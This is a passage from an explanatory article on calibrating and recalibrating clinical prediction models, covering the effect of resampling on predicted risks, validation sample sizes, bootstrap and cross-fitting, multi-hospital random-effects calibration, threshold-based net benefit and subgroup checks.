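Undersampling shifted the risks by about the amount the formula predicts in all four models, and so did oversampling and SMOTE with logistic regression. With boosted trees, SMOTE inflated the risks much less than predicted, as did oversampling in one of the two models. A flexible model can learn to recognise the duplicated or invented patients, so it does not treat all patients as if half of them had the event. Applying the formula to the models with less inflation would make their risks far too low.

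Liu's results fit this explanation. Across five datasets and two kinds of tree model, SMOTE raised the average ECE only from 0.052 to 0.061. Applying the formula to boosted trees after SMOTE did not help (ECE was 0.090 before and 0.096 after), and on one dataset it raised the ECE from 0.035 to 0.082. Isotonic regression fitted on held-out data reduced the average to 0.026. Liu's explanation is that SMOTE changes both the number and the characteristics of patients with the event, so the likelihood ratio no longer holds. Both effects may contribute, and either way the analyst has to fit the correction to real outcomes.

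Undersampling worsened calibration the most in Liu's tests. On the dataset with 34 events, it raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this to the small training set of about 50 cases, because a model trained on a random sample of the same size had an ECE of 0.397. But that sample was also balanced, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of balancing.

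The 2026 clinical study has some weaknesses. Even on the original data, the model for cardiovascular death had an intercept of −3.30, about what balanced training would produce at that outcome's event rate of roughly 3%. The model's builders may therefore already have balanced or weighted the data. Andersen and colleagues also tested only equal numbers of patients with and without the event, and did not compare ways of recalibrating afterwards.

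One of their results favours balancing. In a model of low blood sugar in intensive care, with 3.7 million measurements and an event rate of 1.85%, undersampling raised the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91 and the calibration slope from 0.11 to 0.56. It worsened the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118, but recalibration could reduce that. Undersampling loses less information when there are tens of thousands of events, so a builder could reasonably try it and correct the risks afterwards.

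The pattern is similar outside medicine. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a survey with its own benchmark, compared SMOTE with no resampling in 636 combinations of dataset and model. SMOTE had the better AUROC in 49.7% of them, which is no better than chance, and it worsened the Brier score in 470. But it had the better G-mean, the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity at a fixed cut-off, in 83.5% of comparisons. The G-mean was also the most popular measure in the 71 studies the survey reviewed. Balancing shifts a model's scores relative to the cut-off, which can raise the G-mean even if the model ranks cases no better.

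For a clinical model, the evidence supports training on the original data and choosing the threshold by weighing harms and benefits. A hospital that receives a model trained on balanced data should ask how the data were balanced. After random undersampling, the formula that adjusts for the sampling rate is a good starting point, and the hospital can check the result on its own patients. After SMOTE, or after oversampling with a flexible model, the predicted risks need a correction fitted on held-out patients.

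### An attempt to repair balanced training

In *A deep learning model to dynamically predict cancer-associated thromboembolism*, He, Zheng and colleagues (2026) balanced their training data and then tried to restore correct risks. Their model predicts blood clots in the veins or lungs of people starting drug treatment for cancer. It estimates the risk for each quarter of the following year, using diagnoses and laboratory results up to the start of that quarter.

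The data came from 80,808 patients of the US Veterans Affairs health system, of whom 4,873 (6.0%) had a clot within the year. The event rate fell from 3.2% in the first quarter to 0.9% in the fourth. The researchers trained the model on 60% of the patients, in small batches with roughly equal numbers of cases and non-cases. They used another 20% for calibration and the last 20% for testing.

The recalibration had three steps:

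1. They described the numbers of cases and non-cases in the balanced training data with statistical distributions.
2. They simulated the same balancing in the calibration set, and tuned the distributions until the predicted risks matched the observed proportions.
3. They fitted a smooth curve, a cubic spline, to the rebalanced calibration set, weighting patients by how often the simulated sampling selected them.

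This procedure is much more elaborate than the formula, and the paper does not compare the two. A spline can correct a curved error that the formula would miss. But the researchers also used the calibration set to choose the model's settings, so the model may fit those patients better than new ones. Comparing it with a simple baseline, such as the formula followed by logistic recalibration, would have shown whether the extra steps helped.

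He and colleagues judged the recalibrated model well calibrated from plots, but the article gives no O:E ratios or slopes. Its counts of correct and incorrect classifications allow a partial check. The threshold for each quarter was the event rate in the calibration set:

| Quarter | Threshold | Test patients at or above it | Clots among them | Clots among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 9,349 of 16,132 | 394 (4.2%) | 86 (1.3%) |
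| 2 | 1.9% | 7,209 of 14,226 | 168 (2.3%) | 52 (0.7%) |
| 3 | 1.1% | 6,352 of 12,829 | 119 (1.9%) | 34 (0.5%) |
| 4 | 0.9% | 5,062 of 11,681 | 85 (1.7%) | 16 (0.2%) |

In every quarter, the event rate was higher than the threshold among patients whose predicted risk was above it and lower among those whose predicted risk was below it. By Hoessly's conditions, the model therefore had a higher net benefit than treating everyone or no one at these thresholds.

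The model's predicted risks may have been somewhat too high in the first quarter. It put 58% of patients at or above 3.4%, but only 4.2% of those patients had a clot. The predictions could still be right if most of them were just above 3.4%. An O:E ratio for these patients would help to show which is the case.

The thresholds are also based on event rates, not on weighing the harms of bleeding against the benefits of preventing clots. A threshold of 0.9% means accepting about 110 flagged patients without a clot for each one with a clot. He et al. defend a low threshold because clots are dangerous and preventive drugs work, and in their proposed system a clinician reviews each flagged patient before prescribing.

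The model was then tested on 3,303 patients who started treatment in 2021 or 2022. They had 132 clots in the first quarter but only 16 in the third and 17 in the fourth. Even if the model had predicted exactly 17 clots for the fourth quarter, the 95% interval for the O:E ratio would be 0.62 to 1.61. Although the fourth-quarter group had 2,453 patients, a model that overestimated their risk by 50% could easily have passed the test.

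## When one hospital has few patients

A fourth invented hospital has held-out data on 600 patients, 60 of whom (10%) had an emergency readmission. Its model predicted 84 readmissions. The O:E ratio is 0.71, with a 95% interval of 0.56 to 0.91, so the predicted risks are very probably too high on average. If the analysts split the patients evenly, each half has 30 readmissions, and a ratio of 0.71 in one half has an interval of 0.51 to 1.00. Before fitting any correction, they would lose their one clear finding, that the predicted risks are too high.

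### How many events a check needs

Older advice sets a minimum number of events. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models on samples of different sizes from one large dataset and recommended at least 100 events, ideally 200 or more. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, report that several studies arrived at 100 events and 100 non-events for measures such as the AUROC, and at 200 of each for a smoothed calibration curve. One textbook they cite suggests more than 250 of each, to detect small but important errors. The invented hospital has too few events to meet any of these minimums, even before the split.

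Snell and colleagues then tested the rules by simulating validation studies of perfectly calibrated models, 500 for each combination of event rate, number of events and spread of predicted risks. With about 50 events, the 95% interval for the calibration slope was on average more than 0.5 wide in every combination. With 100 events, it was about 0.4 wide (for example, 0.8 to 1.2) when the event was rare and the predicted risks varied widely. When the predicted risks hardly varied, the interval was more than 1 wide even with 500 events. The slope measures how steeply observed risk rises with predicted risk, and patients with similar risks provide little information about that.

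They also worked through a model that diagnoses deep vein thrombosis, assuming good calibration and an event rate of 22%:

| Measure | Interval width, 100 events | Interval width, 200 events | Target width | Events needed for the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 85 |
| O:E ratio | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.2 (log scale) | 302 |
| Calibration slope | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 531 |

A hospital can therefore learn how well a model ranks its patients long before it learns whether the model's predicted risks are accurate. Snell and colleagues also cite a real model of complications in pre-eclampsia. When other researchers tested it on data with 185 events, the interval for its calibration slope ran from 0.48 to 1.32.

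Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, recommend a separate calculation for each model and setting. The analyst states the expected event rate, AUROC and distribution of predicted risks, and chooses how narrow each interval should be. Each measure then gives its own sample size, and the study needs the largest of them, which is usually the one for the slope. Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, developed the formulas. For a well-calibrated model, the standard error of the slope is

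SE = √(A / (n × (A × C − B²)))

where n is the number of patients, and A, B and C are the averages over patients of p(1 − p), p(1 − p) × logit(p) and p(1 − p) × logit(p)². For a model of heart valve failure with an event rate of 1.8%, the calculation gives at least 9,835 patients, 177 of them with the event.

Riley and colleagues apply the method to a model that predicts deterioration in patients admitted with covid-19, 43% of whom deteriorate. An interval 0.3 wide for the slope takes 949 patients, 408 of them with the event. The AUROC needs only 347 patients and the O:E ratio 423. (The command printed in the article has a target width of 0.12 for the O:E ratio where the text has 0.22. Running it as printed would give about 1,400 patients.)

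They then checked how such a sample affects the calibration curve. For each sample size, they simulated 100 validation studies of a perfectly calibrated model and drew the 100 curves on one plot.

| Patients | Events | Typical spread between curves at the same predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43 | 30 to 40 percentage points at the ends |
| 233 | 100 | 20 to 25 points |
| 466 | 200 | 15 to 20 points |
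| 949 | 408 | 5 to 15 points |
| 2,137 | 918 | 5 to 10 points |

With 100 patients, a calibration curve could show an observed risk anywhere from 0 to 30% for people with a predicted risk below 5%, even though the model's predictions were right for all of them.

To apply the slope formula to the invented hospital, suppose that the model has an AUROC of 0.75 and that the logits follow one bell curve among readmitted patients and another among the rest. Riley and colleagues treat this assumption as a last resort, for when nobody has published the distribution of risks. If the true slope is 1, the 95% interval would run from about 0.56 to 1.44 with 30 events and from 0.69 to 1.31 with 60. An interval 0.3 wide would require about 2,600 patients, more than four times as many as the hospital has. A hospital that cannot collect more patients can still do this calculation before it starts, so that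 it knows how wide the intervals are likely to be.

### Recalibrating on 100 or 500 patients

With few patients, correcting a model can also make its predictions worse. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, a simulation study from October 2026, measures this. Ebrahim knew every simulated patient's true risk, so he could calculate the ICI against that instead of against noisy outcomes.

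Ebrahim built models on 200, 500, 1,000 or 3,000 simulated patients, with event rates of 3%, 10% and 30% and four kinds of relation between predictors and outcome. He recalibrated four of the models on 100 or 500 further patients by changing only the intercept, by logistic recalibration, or by isotonic regression. One of the four was a logistic regression with a penalty that keeps its coefficients stable when events are few. The other three were tabular foundation models, neural networks that their developers train in advance on simulated tables. These networks take the whole development dataset as input and return risks for new patients without any fitting.

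When 500 patients were available for correction, changing the intercept or using logistic recalibration left models built on 500 patients about as good as before or slightly better. The gain was large only where the original model was poor. With 100 patients for correction, both methods and isotonic regression made those models worse. Isotonic regression did worst at both sample sizes. Logistic recalibration on 500 patients also worsened models built on 3,000 patients from the same population.

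| Setting | Patients used for logistic recalibration | ICI before | ICI after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised logistic regression built on 200 patients, event rate 3% | 500 | 0.0190 | 0.0084 |
| Foundation model (TabPFN-3.5) built on 500 patients, event rate 10% | 100 | 0.0153 | 0.0346 |
| Three of the four models, built on 3,000 patients | 500 | Not stated | Higher by 0.004 to 0.011 |
| Real stroke patients, event rate 80% in development and 55% in use | 500 | 0.20 to 0.22 | 0.014 to 0.023 |
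| Real sepsis patients, event rate 4.9% in development and 19% in use | 500 | 0.12 to 0.14 | 0.025 to 0.033 |

Sampling error explains most of this pattern. Recalibration makes the average predicted risk equal the event rate among the patients used for the fit, which may differ from the true rate. If the true rate is 10%, a sample of 100 patients will often have anywhere from 4 to 16 events, and its event rate will differ from the true one by about 2.4 percentage points on average. With 500 patients, the average difference is about 1.1 points, so a correction fitted on them can remove most of a 20-point error but will usually worsen a half-point error. For the invented hospital, the average difference is about 1.4 points if the analysts fit the correction on 300 patients and 1.0 if they use all 600.

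#### Rare events in the simulation

At an event rate of 3%, a model built on 200 patients learns from about six events. The penalised regression then gave risks that were much too extreme, with a median calibration slope of 0.53 when the true relation was linear. These models gained most from recalibration, even though 500 local patients include only about 15 events. A sample of 100 includes about three events and sometimes none, and Ebrahim's averages for 100 patients leave out the samples without events.

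Ebrahim counted a model as weakly calibrated if its average risk, intercept and slope were all close to the truth. At a 3% event rate, the tolerance was 0.3 percentage points for the average risk and 0.1 for the intercept and slope. Even with 3,000 development patients, the regression and two of the foundation models met this standard in only 35% to 50% of samples at the 3% rate, compared with 63% to 83% at the higher rates. The third foundation model, TabICLv2, met it in 1% to 3% of samples at the 3% rate, and its average predicted risk was more than a fifth too low. Much of the error seems to come from a default setting that makes its predicted risks more extreme.

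A small hospital that builds its own model instead of correcting someone else's may get a poor one even if it follows the usual sample-size formulas. These formulas aim for an average calibration slope of 0.9, but Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2025) point out in *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* that the slope varies widely between samples. They propose choosing the sample size so that the slope has, for example, an 80% chance of falling between 0.85 and 1.15.

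#### What the tests missed

Ebrahim also ran calibration tests on 1,000 new patients per simulated study, or 3,334 at the 3% event rate. When the true ICI was 0.01, the Cox, GiViTI and EDGE tests rejected the model about 40% of the time and the Hosmer–Lemeshow test 35%. The le Cessie–van Houwelingen test, which also uses the patients' characteristics, rejected it 56% of the time. When the true ICI was 0.05, the Cox, GiViTI and EDGE tests rejected the model 98% of the time.

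He then tried recalibrating a model on 500 patients if the Cox test rejected its original risks, and flagging it as inadequate if EDGE still rejected the recalibrated risks. A flag was correct 86% to 88% of the time, but only about half of the recalibrated models without a flag were adequately calibrated. A hospital with 300 patients in its assessment half would miss still more errors.

#### How far the results reach

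The stroke and sepsis results are weaker evidence than the simulation. Ebrahim labels them exploratory because he departed from his registered plan in several ways, including dropping three planned analyses. Nobody knows real patients' true risks, so the ICI for these patients comes from observed outcomes. After recalibration, EDGE still rejected the models in 37% to 100% of the repeated analyses, depending on the outcome, so recalibration had not removed every error.

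In the simulation, the patients used for recalibration came from the same population as the development patients. The simulated results therefore show how much recalibration worsens predictions when the population has not shifted, and only the real data show how much it helps after a shift. Ebrahim also drew 1,000 random designs to see whether his fixed scenarios were typical, and found that for comparisons between models they often were not. He did not test recalibration in the random designs, so his simulated recalibration results come only from the fixed scenarios. He also developed EDGE, which matters for the comparison of tests but not for the recalibration results.

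Ebrahim recommends logistic recalibration on at least 500 local patients when the development sample was small or the population differs, and no recalibration when the development sample was large and came from the same population. The figure of 500 is a rough guide, because he tested only samples of 100 and 500. Judging by the arithmetic above, the size of the original error seems to matter as much as the number of patients. The invented model's average risk is 4 percentage points too high, while a correction fitted on 600 patients would add an error of about 1 point.

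### The case against splitting

Statisticians have argued against random splitting for more than twenty years. In *Internal validation of predictive models*, Steyerberg, Harrell and colleagues (2001) drew samples of 572 to 9,165 patients from the GUSTO-I trial, built models on them to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, and measured how well each model performed on the remaining patients. Splitting a sample into two parts gave estimates that were too pessimistic and varied widely. Cross-validation, which leaves out a tenth of the sample at a time, had little bias but did not suit every measure. The bootstrap gave stable estimates with little bias.

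*Validation in prediction research* (Steyerberg, 2018) shows how misleading a very small test set can be. Researchers had built a leukaemia model on 44 patients and tested it on ten. Three of the ten relapsed, and the model separated them perfectly from the other seven. Steyerberg simulated 100,000 tests of that size. A model with a true AUROC of 0.7 separated the patients perfectly in 6% of the tests and did worse than chance in 15%. With 100 events, the estimates still varied by about 0.05 either way. He concludes that researchers should abandon random splitting, because it wastes scarce data in small studies and answers an uninteresting question in huge ones, where differences between hospitals matter more than average performance.

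In *Split-Sample Model Validation*, Harrell (2017) considers randomly splitting patients into training and test sets unreliable with fewer than about 20,000 patients, because a second split would often give a noticeably different result. He also objects, as others do, that researchers can split again until they like the result, and that a model refitted on all the data has not itself been tested.

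All three sources discuss data used to build a model. The hypothetical hospital received a finished model, so the problem arises only for the correction. The correction has only one or two parameters, so halving the data harms it less than it would harm a model with eight predictors. This somewhat weakens the objection that splitting is pessimistic. The objection that splitting is unstable still holds, because a half with 30 events gives the same wide intervals whatever the analysts are assessing.

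Splitting has some advantages. Harrell accepts it when another researcher holds the test patients' data, since nobody can then adjust the analysis to suit the result. Resampling gives a fair estimate of performance only if the computer can repeat every choice the analysts made, and it cannot repeat a decision that someone made after looking at a plot. A split by date also tests the correction on later patients, which resampling records from all dates together cannot do. Harrell would rather include the effect of time in the model, but a hospital that receives a finished formula can seldom do that. A hospital with 60 events is probably best off resampling now and checking the correction on new patients as they accumulate.

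### Ways to use all 600 patients

Repeated splitting, which Ruberu and colleagues used, changes the usual procedure least. Analysts split the patients into random halves 100 times or more and average the results, so the estimate no longer depends on a single split. The average still describes a correction fitted on 30 events, which is worse than the one the hospital could fit on all 60. The spread of the results is not a confidence interval, because every split uses the same 600 people.

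Cross-fitting wastes less:

1. Divide the patients into ten groups of 60, with six readmissions in each.
2. Fit the correction on nine groups, which contain 54 readmissions.
3. Apply it to the patients in the tenth group.
4. Repeat until every patient has a corrected risk from a fit that excluded them.
5. Draw one calibration curve and calculate the slope from all 600 corrected risks.
6. Repeat the whole procedure with new groups and average the measures.

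Harrell estimates that cross-validation needs about 100 repeats to match the bootstrap. Putting equal numbers of readmissions in every group forces the observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio close to 1, as a stratified split does.

The bootstrap estimates how much a correction flatters itself on the patients used to fit it, which statisticians call optimism:

1. Fit the correction on all 600 patients and calculate its log loss on the same patients.
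2. Draw 600 patients with replacement. About 380 different people will appear, some of them several times.
3. Fit the correction on this new sample, making every choice again that the analysts made the first time.
4. Calculate the log loss of the new correction in the new sample and in the original 600.
5. Subtract the first of these values from the second to get the optimism.
6. Repeat several hundred times, average the optimism, and add it to the log loss from step 1.

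The analysts should let the number of readmissions vary between bootstrap samples. If every sample has exactly 60, the bootstrap will leave out the uncertainty in the average risk. The bootstrap also works poorly for isotonic regression, because each sample contains most of the original 600 people and the fitted step function partly reproduces their individual outcomes.

For log loss, a good approximation of the optimism that needs no resampling is about k/n, where k is the number of parameters in the correction and n is the number of patients. In the invented hospital, the intercept-only correction shifts every logit by −0.42 and lowers the log loss by 0.0081 in the hospital's own patients. Subtracting the optimism of 1/600 leaves an expected gain of 0.0064 in similar new patients. Adding a slope (logistic recalibration), estimated at 0.90 with an interval of 0.59 to 1.21, raises the apparent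 gain to 0.0085, but the optimism rises to 2/600 and the expected gain falls to 0.0051. The intercept-only correction is therefore the better choice here.

The hospital then releases the correction fitted on all 600 patients. The estimate from cross-fitting or the bootstrap describes that correction better than an estimate from a single half would.

### Borrowing from other hospitals

If other hospitals use the same model, their patients' data can help calibrate it. The simplest approach is to pool all the patients and fit one correction, which assumes that the model errs in the same way everywhere. Fitting a separate correction for each hospital avoids this assumption but leaves small hospitals with very uncertain results. A random-effects model is a compromise that treats each hospital's error as a draw from a common distribution and pulls each hospital's estimate towards the average, most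 strongly where the hospital has little data.

For the shift in logit, the weight on the hospital's own estimate is

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true shifts between hospitals and σ is the standard error of the hospital's own estimate. Suppose the average shift across the invented hospital's partners is −0.10 and τ is 0.30. The hospital's own shift of −0.42 has a standard error of 0.14, so w is about 0.82 and the combined estimate is −0.36. A hospital with the same shift but only six readmissions would have a standard error of about 0.45 and a weight of 0.31. Its combined estimate would be −0.20, much closer to the average.

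Barreñada, De Cock Campo and colleagues (2025), in *Clustered flexible calibration plots for binary outcomes using random effects modeling*, extend this idea to the whole calibration curve. They illustrate it with a version of the ovarian tumour model ADNEX in 2,489 patients from 17 hospitals, which they merged into 14 centres. The centres had between 38 and 360 patients each, and between 16% and 72% of their patients had a malignant tumour. The researchers compare three methods:

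- Grouped curves sort each centre's patients into ten groups by predicted risk, then average the matching groups across centres.
- Two-stage curves fit a smooth curve in each centre, then average the heights of the curves at 100 points along the risk scale. Centres with more precise curves get more weight.
- Mixed-model curves come from a single regression on all the patients, with one smooth curve for the average centre and a smooth deviation from it for each centre.

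All three showed that ADNEX underestimated risk on average, as did a curve that ignored the centres. The results differed in the amount of uncertainty around the curve. Because a confidence interval describes the average centre, the relevant interval for a hospital about to adopt a model is the prediction interval, which shows where a new centre's curve might lie.

Barreñada and colleagues then simulated data with 5 or 30 centres and 20 or 200 events in each. The mixed model and the two-stage method with spline curves came closest to the true average curve. The method that ignored centres did considerably worse, especially when centres differed strongly. In a second test, they generated a million artificial patients for each of ten real hospitals and compared each hospital's estimated curve with its true one. When the true risks followed a logistic regression, the mixed model was always best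 or tied for best. When they followed a random forest, the mixed model was best below 500 events per hospital, and separate loess curves were best above that. Few hospitals have 500 events, so the mixed model is the natural choice for a small hospital that wants to see its own curve.

The prediction intervals did less well, coming close to their intended coverage only with many events per centre and modest differences between centres. Otherwise they were mostly too narrow, particularly at risks far from the event rate, and adding more centres with only 20 events each made the coverage worse. A new hospital's curve could therefore lie outside the published band more often than one time in twenty. The first simulation was also a relatively easy test of the methods, because the centres differed only in their baseline risk and not in the effect of the predictor.

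### Uncertainty from the model and from the sample

More patients, from one hospital or several, make the estimate of a model's calibration more precise. They do nothing about the chance variation that entered when the developers built the model. Sadatsafavi and colleagues (November 2026), whose wider band around the calibration curve includes that variation, calculate how much of the uncertainty in any performance measure comes from each source:

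total variance = variance across possible models + average sampling variance

The possible models are those that the developers might have obtained from other samples of the same size. For a regression model, the analyst estimates the two parts as follows:

1. Draw a set of coefficients at random from the distribution that the developers' estimates and standard errors imply, including the correlations between coefficients.
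2. Use these coefficients to calculate a risk for every validation patient.
3. Calculate the performance measure and its usual sampling variance.
4. Repeat several thousand times.
5. Take the variance of the measure across the draws as the model's part, and the average of the sampling variances as the validation part.

The ICI has no simple formula for its sampling variance, so the analyst also has to resample the validation patients in each draw.

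In their case study, the researchers used one region of the GUSTO data, with 1,231 patients and 99 deaths, to build a model that predicts death after a heart attack. They tested it on another region, with 1,717 patients and 95 deaths. The last column of the table, calculated from their shares, shows how much narrower the combined interval would be with twice as many validation patients.

| Measure | Share of variance due to the model | Narrowing from doubling the validation patients |
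|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 12% | 25% |
| Log loss | 18% | 23% |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | 26% | 21% |
| AUROC | 36% | 17% |
| O:E ratio (log scale) | 57% | 11% |
| ICI | 68% | 8% |
| Calibration slope | 78% | 6% |

The slope was 1.13, with a usual interval of 0.91 to 1.34. Including both kinds of uncertainty widened the interval to 0.67 to 1.58. The O:E ratio was 0.76, with a usual interval of 0.63 to 0.92 and a combined interval of 0.56 to 1.02.

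The usual interval for the O:E ratio lies entirely below 1, so this particular formula very probably overestimates risk in the second region. The combined interval includes 1, so a model rebuilt in the same way on another sample might not overestimate it. The case study supports improving the model if calibration is the priority, and adding validation patients if the priority is net benefit at a 10% threshold.

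The shares also depend on sample size. Sadatsafavi and colleagues repeated the analysis with development and validation samples of between 680 and 20,415 patients. Precision for the Brier score, AUROC and net benefit depended mainly on the size of the validation sample, while precision for the calibration measures depended on the sizes of both samples. These results come from a single dataset and one kind of model, and they include only the uncertainty from limited numbers of patients. Differences in how two hospitals record blood pressure, for example, would add more uncertainty.

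The method may be hard for a small hospital to apply because it requires the standard errors of the model's coefficients and the correlations between them, and many published models come without these. The hospital can ask the developers for these values or for several hundred versions of the model refitted on bootstrap samples of the development data, which serve the same purpose.

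## Deciding whether the model can be used

Once the analysts have judged the correction on the assessment half, the hospital can use the model as it is, use the corrected version, rebuild the model, or do without one. The choice depends mostly on patients whose risk is near the decision threshold.

### Calibration near the decision threshold

The table uses the assessment half of the smaller invented hospital. Each patient's risk is taken to be the mean for their group, and nurses are assumed to visit everyone at or above the threshold.

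| Threshold | Visits, uncorrected risks | Visits, corrected risks | Net benefit, uncorrected | Net benefit, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 800 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| 10% | 600 | 400 | 0.044 | 0.048 |
| 15% | 400 | 200 | 0.027 | 0.025 |
| 20% | 400 | 200 | 0.004 | 0.014 |
| 30% | 200 | 0 | −0.013 | 0 |

At a 20% threshold, the correction raises net benefit from 0.004 to 0.014 per patient, or about 10 more net true positives per 1,000 patients. Among those 1,000, nurses visit 32 fewer patients who come back and 168 fewer who don't. Net benefit at this threshold subtracts one useful visit for every four unnecessary ones.

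The two versions lead to different care only for patients whom the correction moves across the threshold. If it moves a share m of all patients from above the threshold t to below it, and a proportion o of them have the event, net benefit changes by

m × (t − o) / (1 − t)

In the example this is 0.2 × (0.20 − 0.16)/0.8, or 0.01. The correction is helpful if the event rate among these patients is below the threshold and harmful if it is above. The largest error on the curve, at a predicted risk of 43%, does not affect this value.

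The gain therefore depends entirely on 200 patients, of whom 32 came back. Their event rate is 16%, with a 95% interval of 11.6% to 21.7%, which includes the threshold. The analysts can narrow the interval by adding the matching group from the calibration half, where 30 of 200 came back. This is valid because they are estimating how often patients with an uncorrected risk of 20% come back, and they froze the model before looking at either half. The combined rate is 15.5%, with an interval of 12.3% to 19.4%, so the case for not visiting these patients is fairly good.

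At a 15% threshold, the correction slightly lowers net benefit because it puts the same group at 14.9%, just under the threshold. That loss is partly a result of giving 200 people the same risk. Real patients' risks would fall on both sides of 15%.

### Choosing among the four options

| What the analysts find | Decision |
|---|---|
| Risks near the threshold match outcomes, and net benefit is higher than for treating everyone, treating no one, or current practice | Use the model as it is |
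| The model ranks patients well but its risks near the threshold are wrong, and the correction raises net benefit in the assessment half | Use the corrected version |
| The model ranks patients poorly, or gives the same risk to groups with different event rates, and the hospital has enough events to build on | Rebuild it |
| No version does better than current practice, or there are too few events to tell | Do not use it |

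Rebuilding a model takes far more data than correcting it. Rebuilding was feasible for the coronary artery model that did badly in Innsbruck, because 44% of the 4,888 patients there had blocked arteries. Van Calster and colleagues report that re-estimating the predictors' coefficients improved calibration. A correction based on event rates alone would have made calibration worse. Blocked arteries were more common in Innsbruck than in the patients used to build the model (44% against 31%), so that correction would have raised predicted risks that were already too high.

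A model can have a higher net benefit than treating everyone or treating no one and still not be worth using. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements do not measurably improve 30-day* (Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that uses the first six hours of intensive care records to predict death in hospital within 30 days. The network was built at a Boston hospital and applied unchanged to records from 208 other US hospitals, where its net benefit was higher than that of either policy. But those hospitals already had APACHE IVa, an established severity score, which had an AUROC of 0.87 against the network's 0.72 and a higher net benefit at every threshold examined. The comparison somewhat favours APACHE, which uses 24 hours of data. A hospital that needs a prediction after six hours might still want the network, but it would have to flag 75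 of every 100 patients to find 90% of deaths.

### Correcting first or finding the cause first

Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) argue in *Against reflexive recalibration* that the first response to miscalibration should be to look for its cause. On this view, the hypothetical hospital should investigate why its risks were too high before applying its correction.

The main argument is a thought experiment. Researchers at Hospital A build Model X, which predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. The model is miscalibrated at Hospital B because pathologists at the two hospitals evaluate tumours differently, so researchers there recalibrate it to make Model X*. Which model is better depends on which way of evaluating tumours is usual.

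| Pathology practice | Better model |
|---|---|
| Hospital A is typical and Hospital B is an outlier | X in most places |
| Hospital B is typical and Hospital A is something of an outlier | X* in most places |
| Both practices are common | X or X*, depending on each hospital's practice |
| Three practices are common | X, X* or a new third model, depending on each hospital's practice |
| Hospital A is typical and Hospital B is about to adopt its practice | X, even at Hospital B |

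Swaminathan and colleagues conclude that adopting X* without asking why would probably cause harm if Hospital B is an outlier or is about to switch. If two or three practices are common, the results would only be worse than they could be.

Most of this harm falls on other hospitals that adopt X*. X* is the right model for Hospital B's own patients today in every case, and only the planned switch will make it wrong. The thought experiment is therefore a strong argument against publishing a locally corrected model as an improvement for everyone. It is a weaker argument against a hospital correcting risks for its own use, though the hospital needs to know whether the cause is about to disappear.

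Finding a cause of poor calibration can also help other clinics, which can use that knowledge without collecting new data. Swaminathan and colleagues describe a prostate cancer model built on a screening trial that recorded every participant's family history. Clinics tend to note only serious cases, such as a close relative with aggressive cancer at a young age, so a recorded family history indicates a higher risk in a clinic than in the trial.

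The intensive care study gives a better reason to look for the cause of miscalibration, which in that case was a programming mismatch in how the software filled in missing inputs. Only 18.4% of the network's inputs could be reconstructed from the records of the 208 hospitals, and the software had to fill in the rest. When it filled them in by one rule during training and another in use, the average predicted risk was 33 percentage points too high and the AUROC was 0.59. With the same rule both times, the average was off by 1.9 points and the AUROC was 0.73. The mismatch raised no error message. Recalibration would have matched the average predicted risk to the event rate, but the network would still have barely been able to rank patients by risk.

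The case for correcting first is that many causes of poor calibration cannot be identified. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) argued that a model's predictors only partly capture the differences between hospitals and regions, so analysts should consider updating a poorly calibrated model for the place where doctors will use it. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) consider a test at another hospital insufficient to establish that a model is safe or useful, and propose that hospitals repeatedly test their models on their own patients.

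Swaminathan and colleagues doubt that every hospital can do this. About 5,000 US hospitals have an intensive care unit, often with fewer than five beds, and 5,000 separate studies of one sepsis model would cost too much. They also point out that nobody has defined "local". Patients in London probably differ more from those in North East England than from those in Paris.

The two positions are closer than they look, and Nigam Shah of Stanford is an author of both papers. Youssef and colleagues address how often to check a model, and Swaminathan and colleagues address what to do when a check finds a problem. Swaminathan and colleagues accept that recalibration is often right, and that analysts with limited time can act on a partial understanding of the cause. Delay also wastes nurses' time. At a 20% threshold, the uncorrected model sends them on 168 unnecessary visits and 32 useful ones per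 1,000 patients.

A reasonable order for a hospital is:

1. Look for faults in the data, such as wrong units, changed diagnosis codes or a different rule for missing values. Fix any fault and repeat the checks.
2. Compare the definition of the event, the main predictors and the event rate with those in the developers' report.
3. Ask clinicians how local practice differs and what will change soon.
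4. If the difference looks lasting, or no cause emerges within a few weeks, use the correction locally and set a date to review it.

A different mix of patients does not necessarily make a model miscalibrated. If a model gives old and young patients the right risk of a future event, admitting more old patients raises the average prediction and the event rate together, so the model stays calibrated. Diagnostic models behave differently because the disease causes the findings that the model uses. When the disease becomes more common, the same findings mean a higher risk than the model predicts.

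### Checking subgroups

Recalibrating a model on all patients together can leave its predicted risks too high for one group and too low for another. Liou, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, studied a model that five New York hospitals have used since 2020 to decide which patients a dietitian should see first. They fitted logistic recalibration on 49,652 patients admitted in 2021 and 2022 and tested it on 17,278 admitted in 2023, 23% of whom were malnourished.

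| Patients | Intercept, slope and ICI before | Intercept, slope and ICI after |
|---|---|---|
| All | −1.17, 1.37, 0.19 | −0.07, 0.88, 0.01 |
| Black | −1.07, 1.43, 0.17 | 0.00, 0.91, 0.01 |
| White | −1.17, 1.29, 0.20 | −0.15, 0.82, 0.02 |
| Men | −0.88, 1.40, 0.15 | 0.00, 0.88, 0.02 |
| Women | −1.49, 1.42, 0.24 | −0.11, 0.91, 0.01 |

The intercepts seem to come from a regression that also estimated the slope, so they are not strictly calibration intercepts. They can still be used to compare men and women because the two slopes were almost equal. At the same predicted risk, a woman's odds of malnutrition were a little over half a man's.

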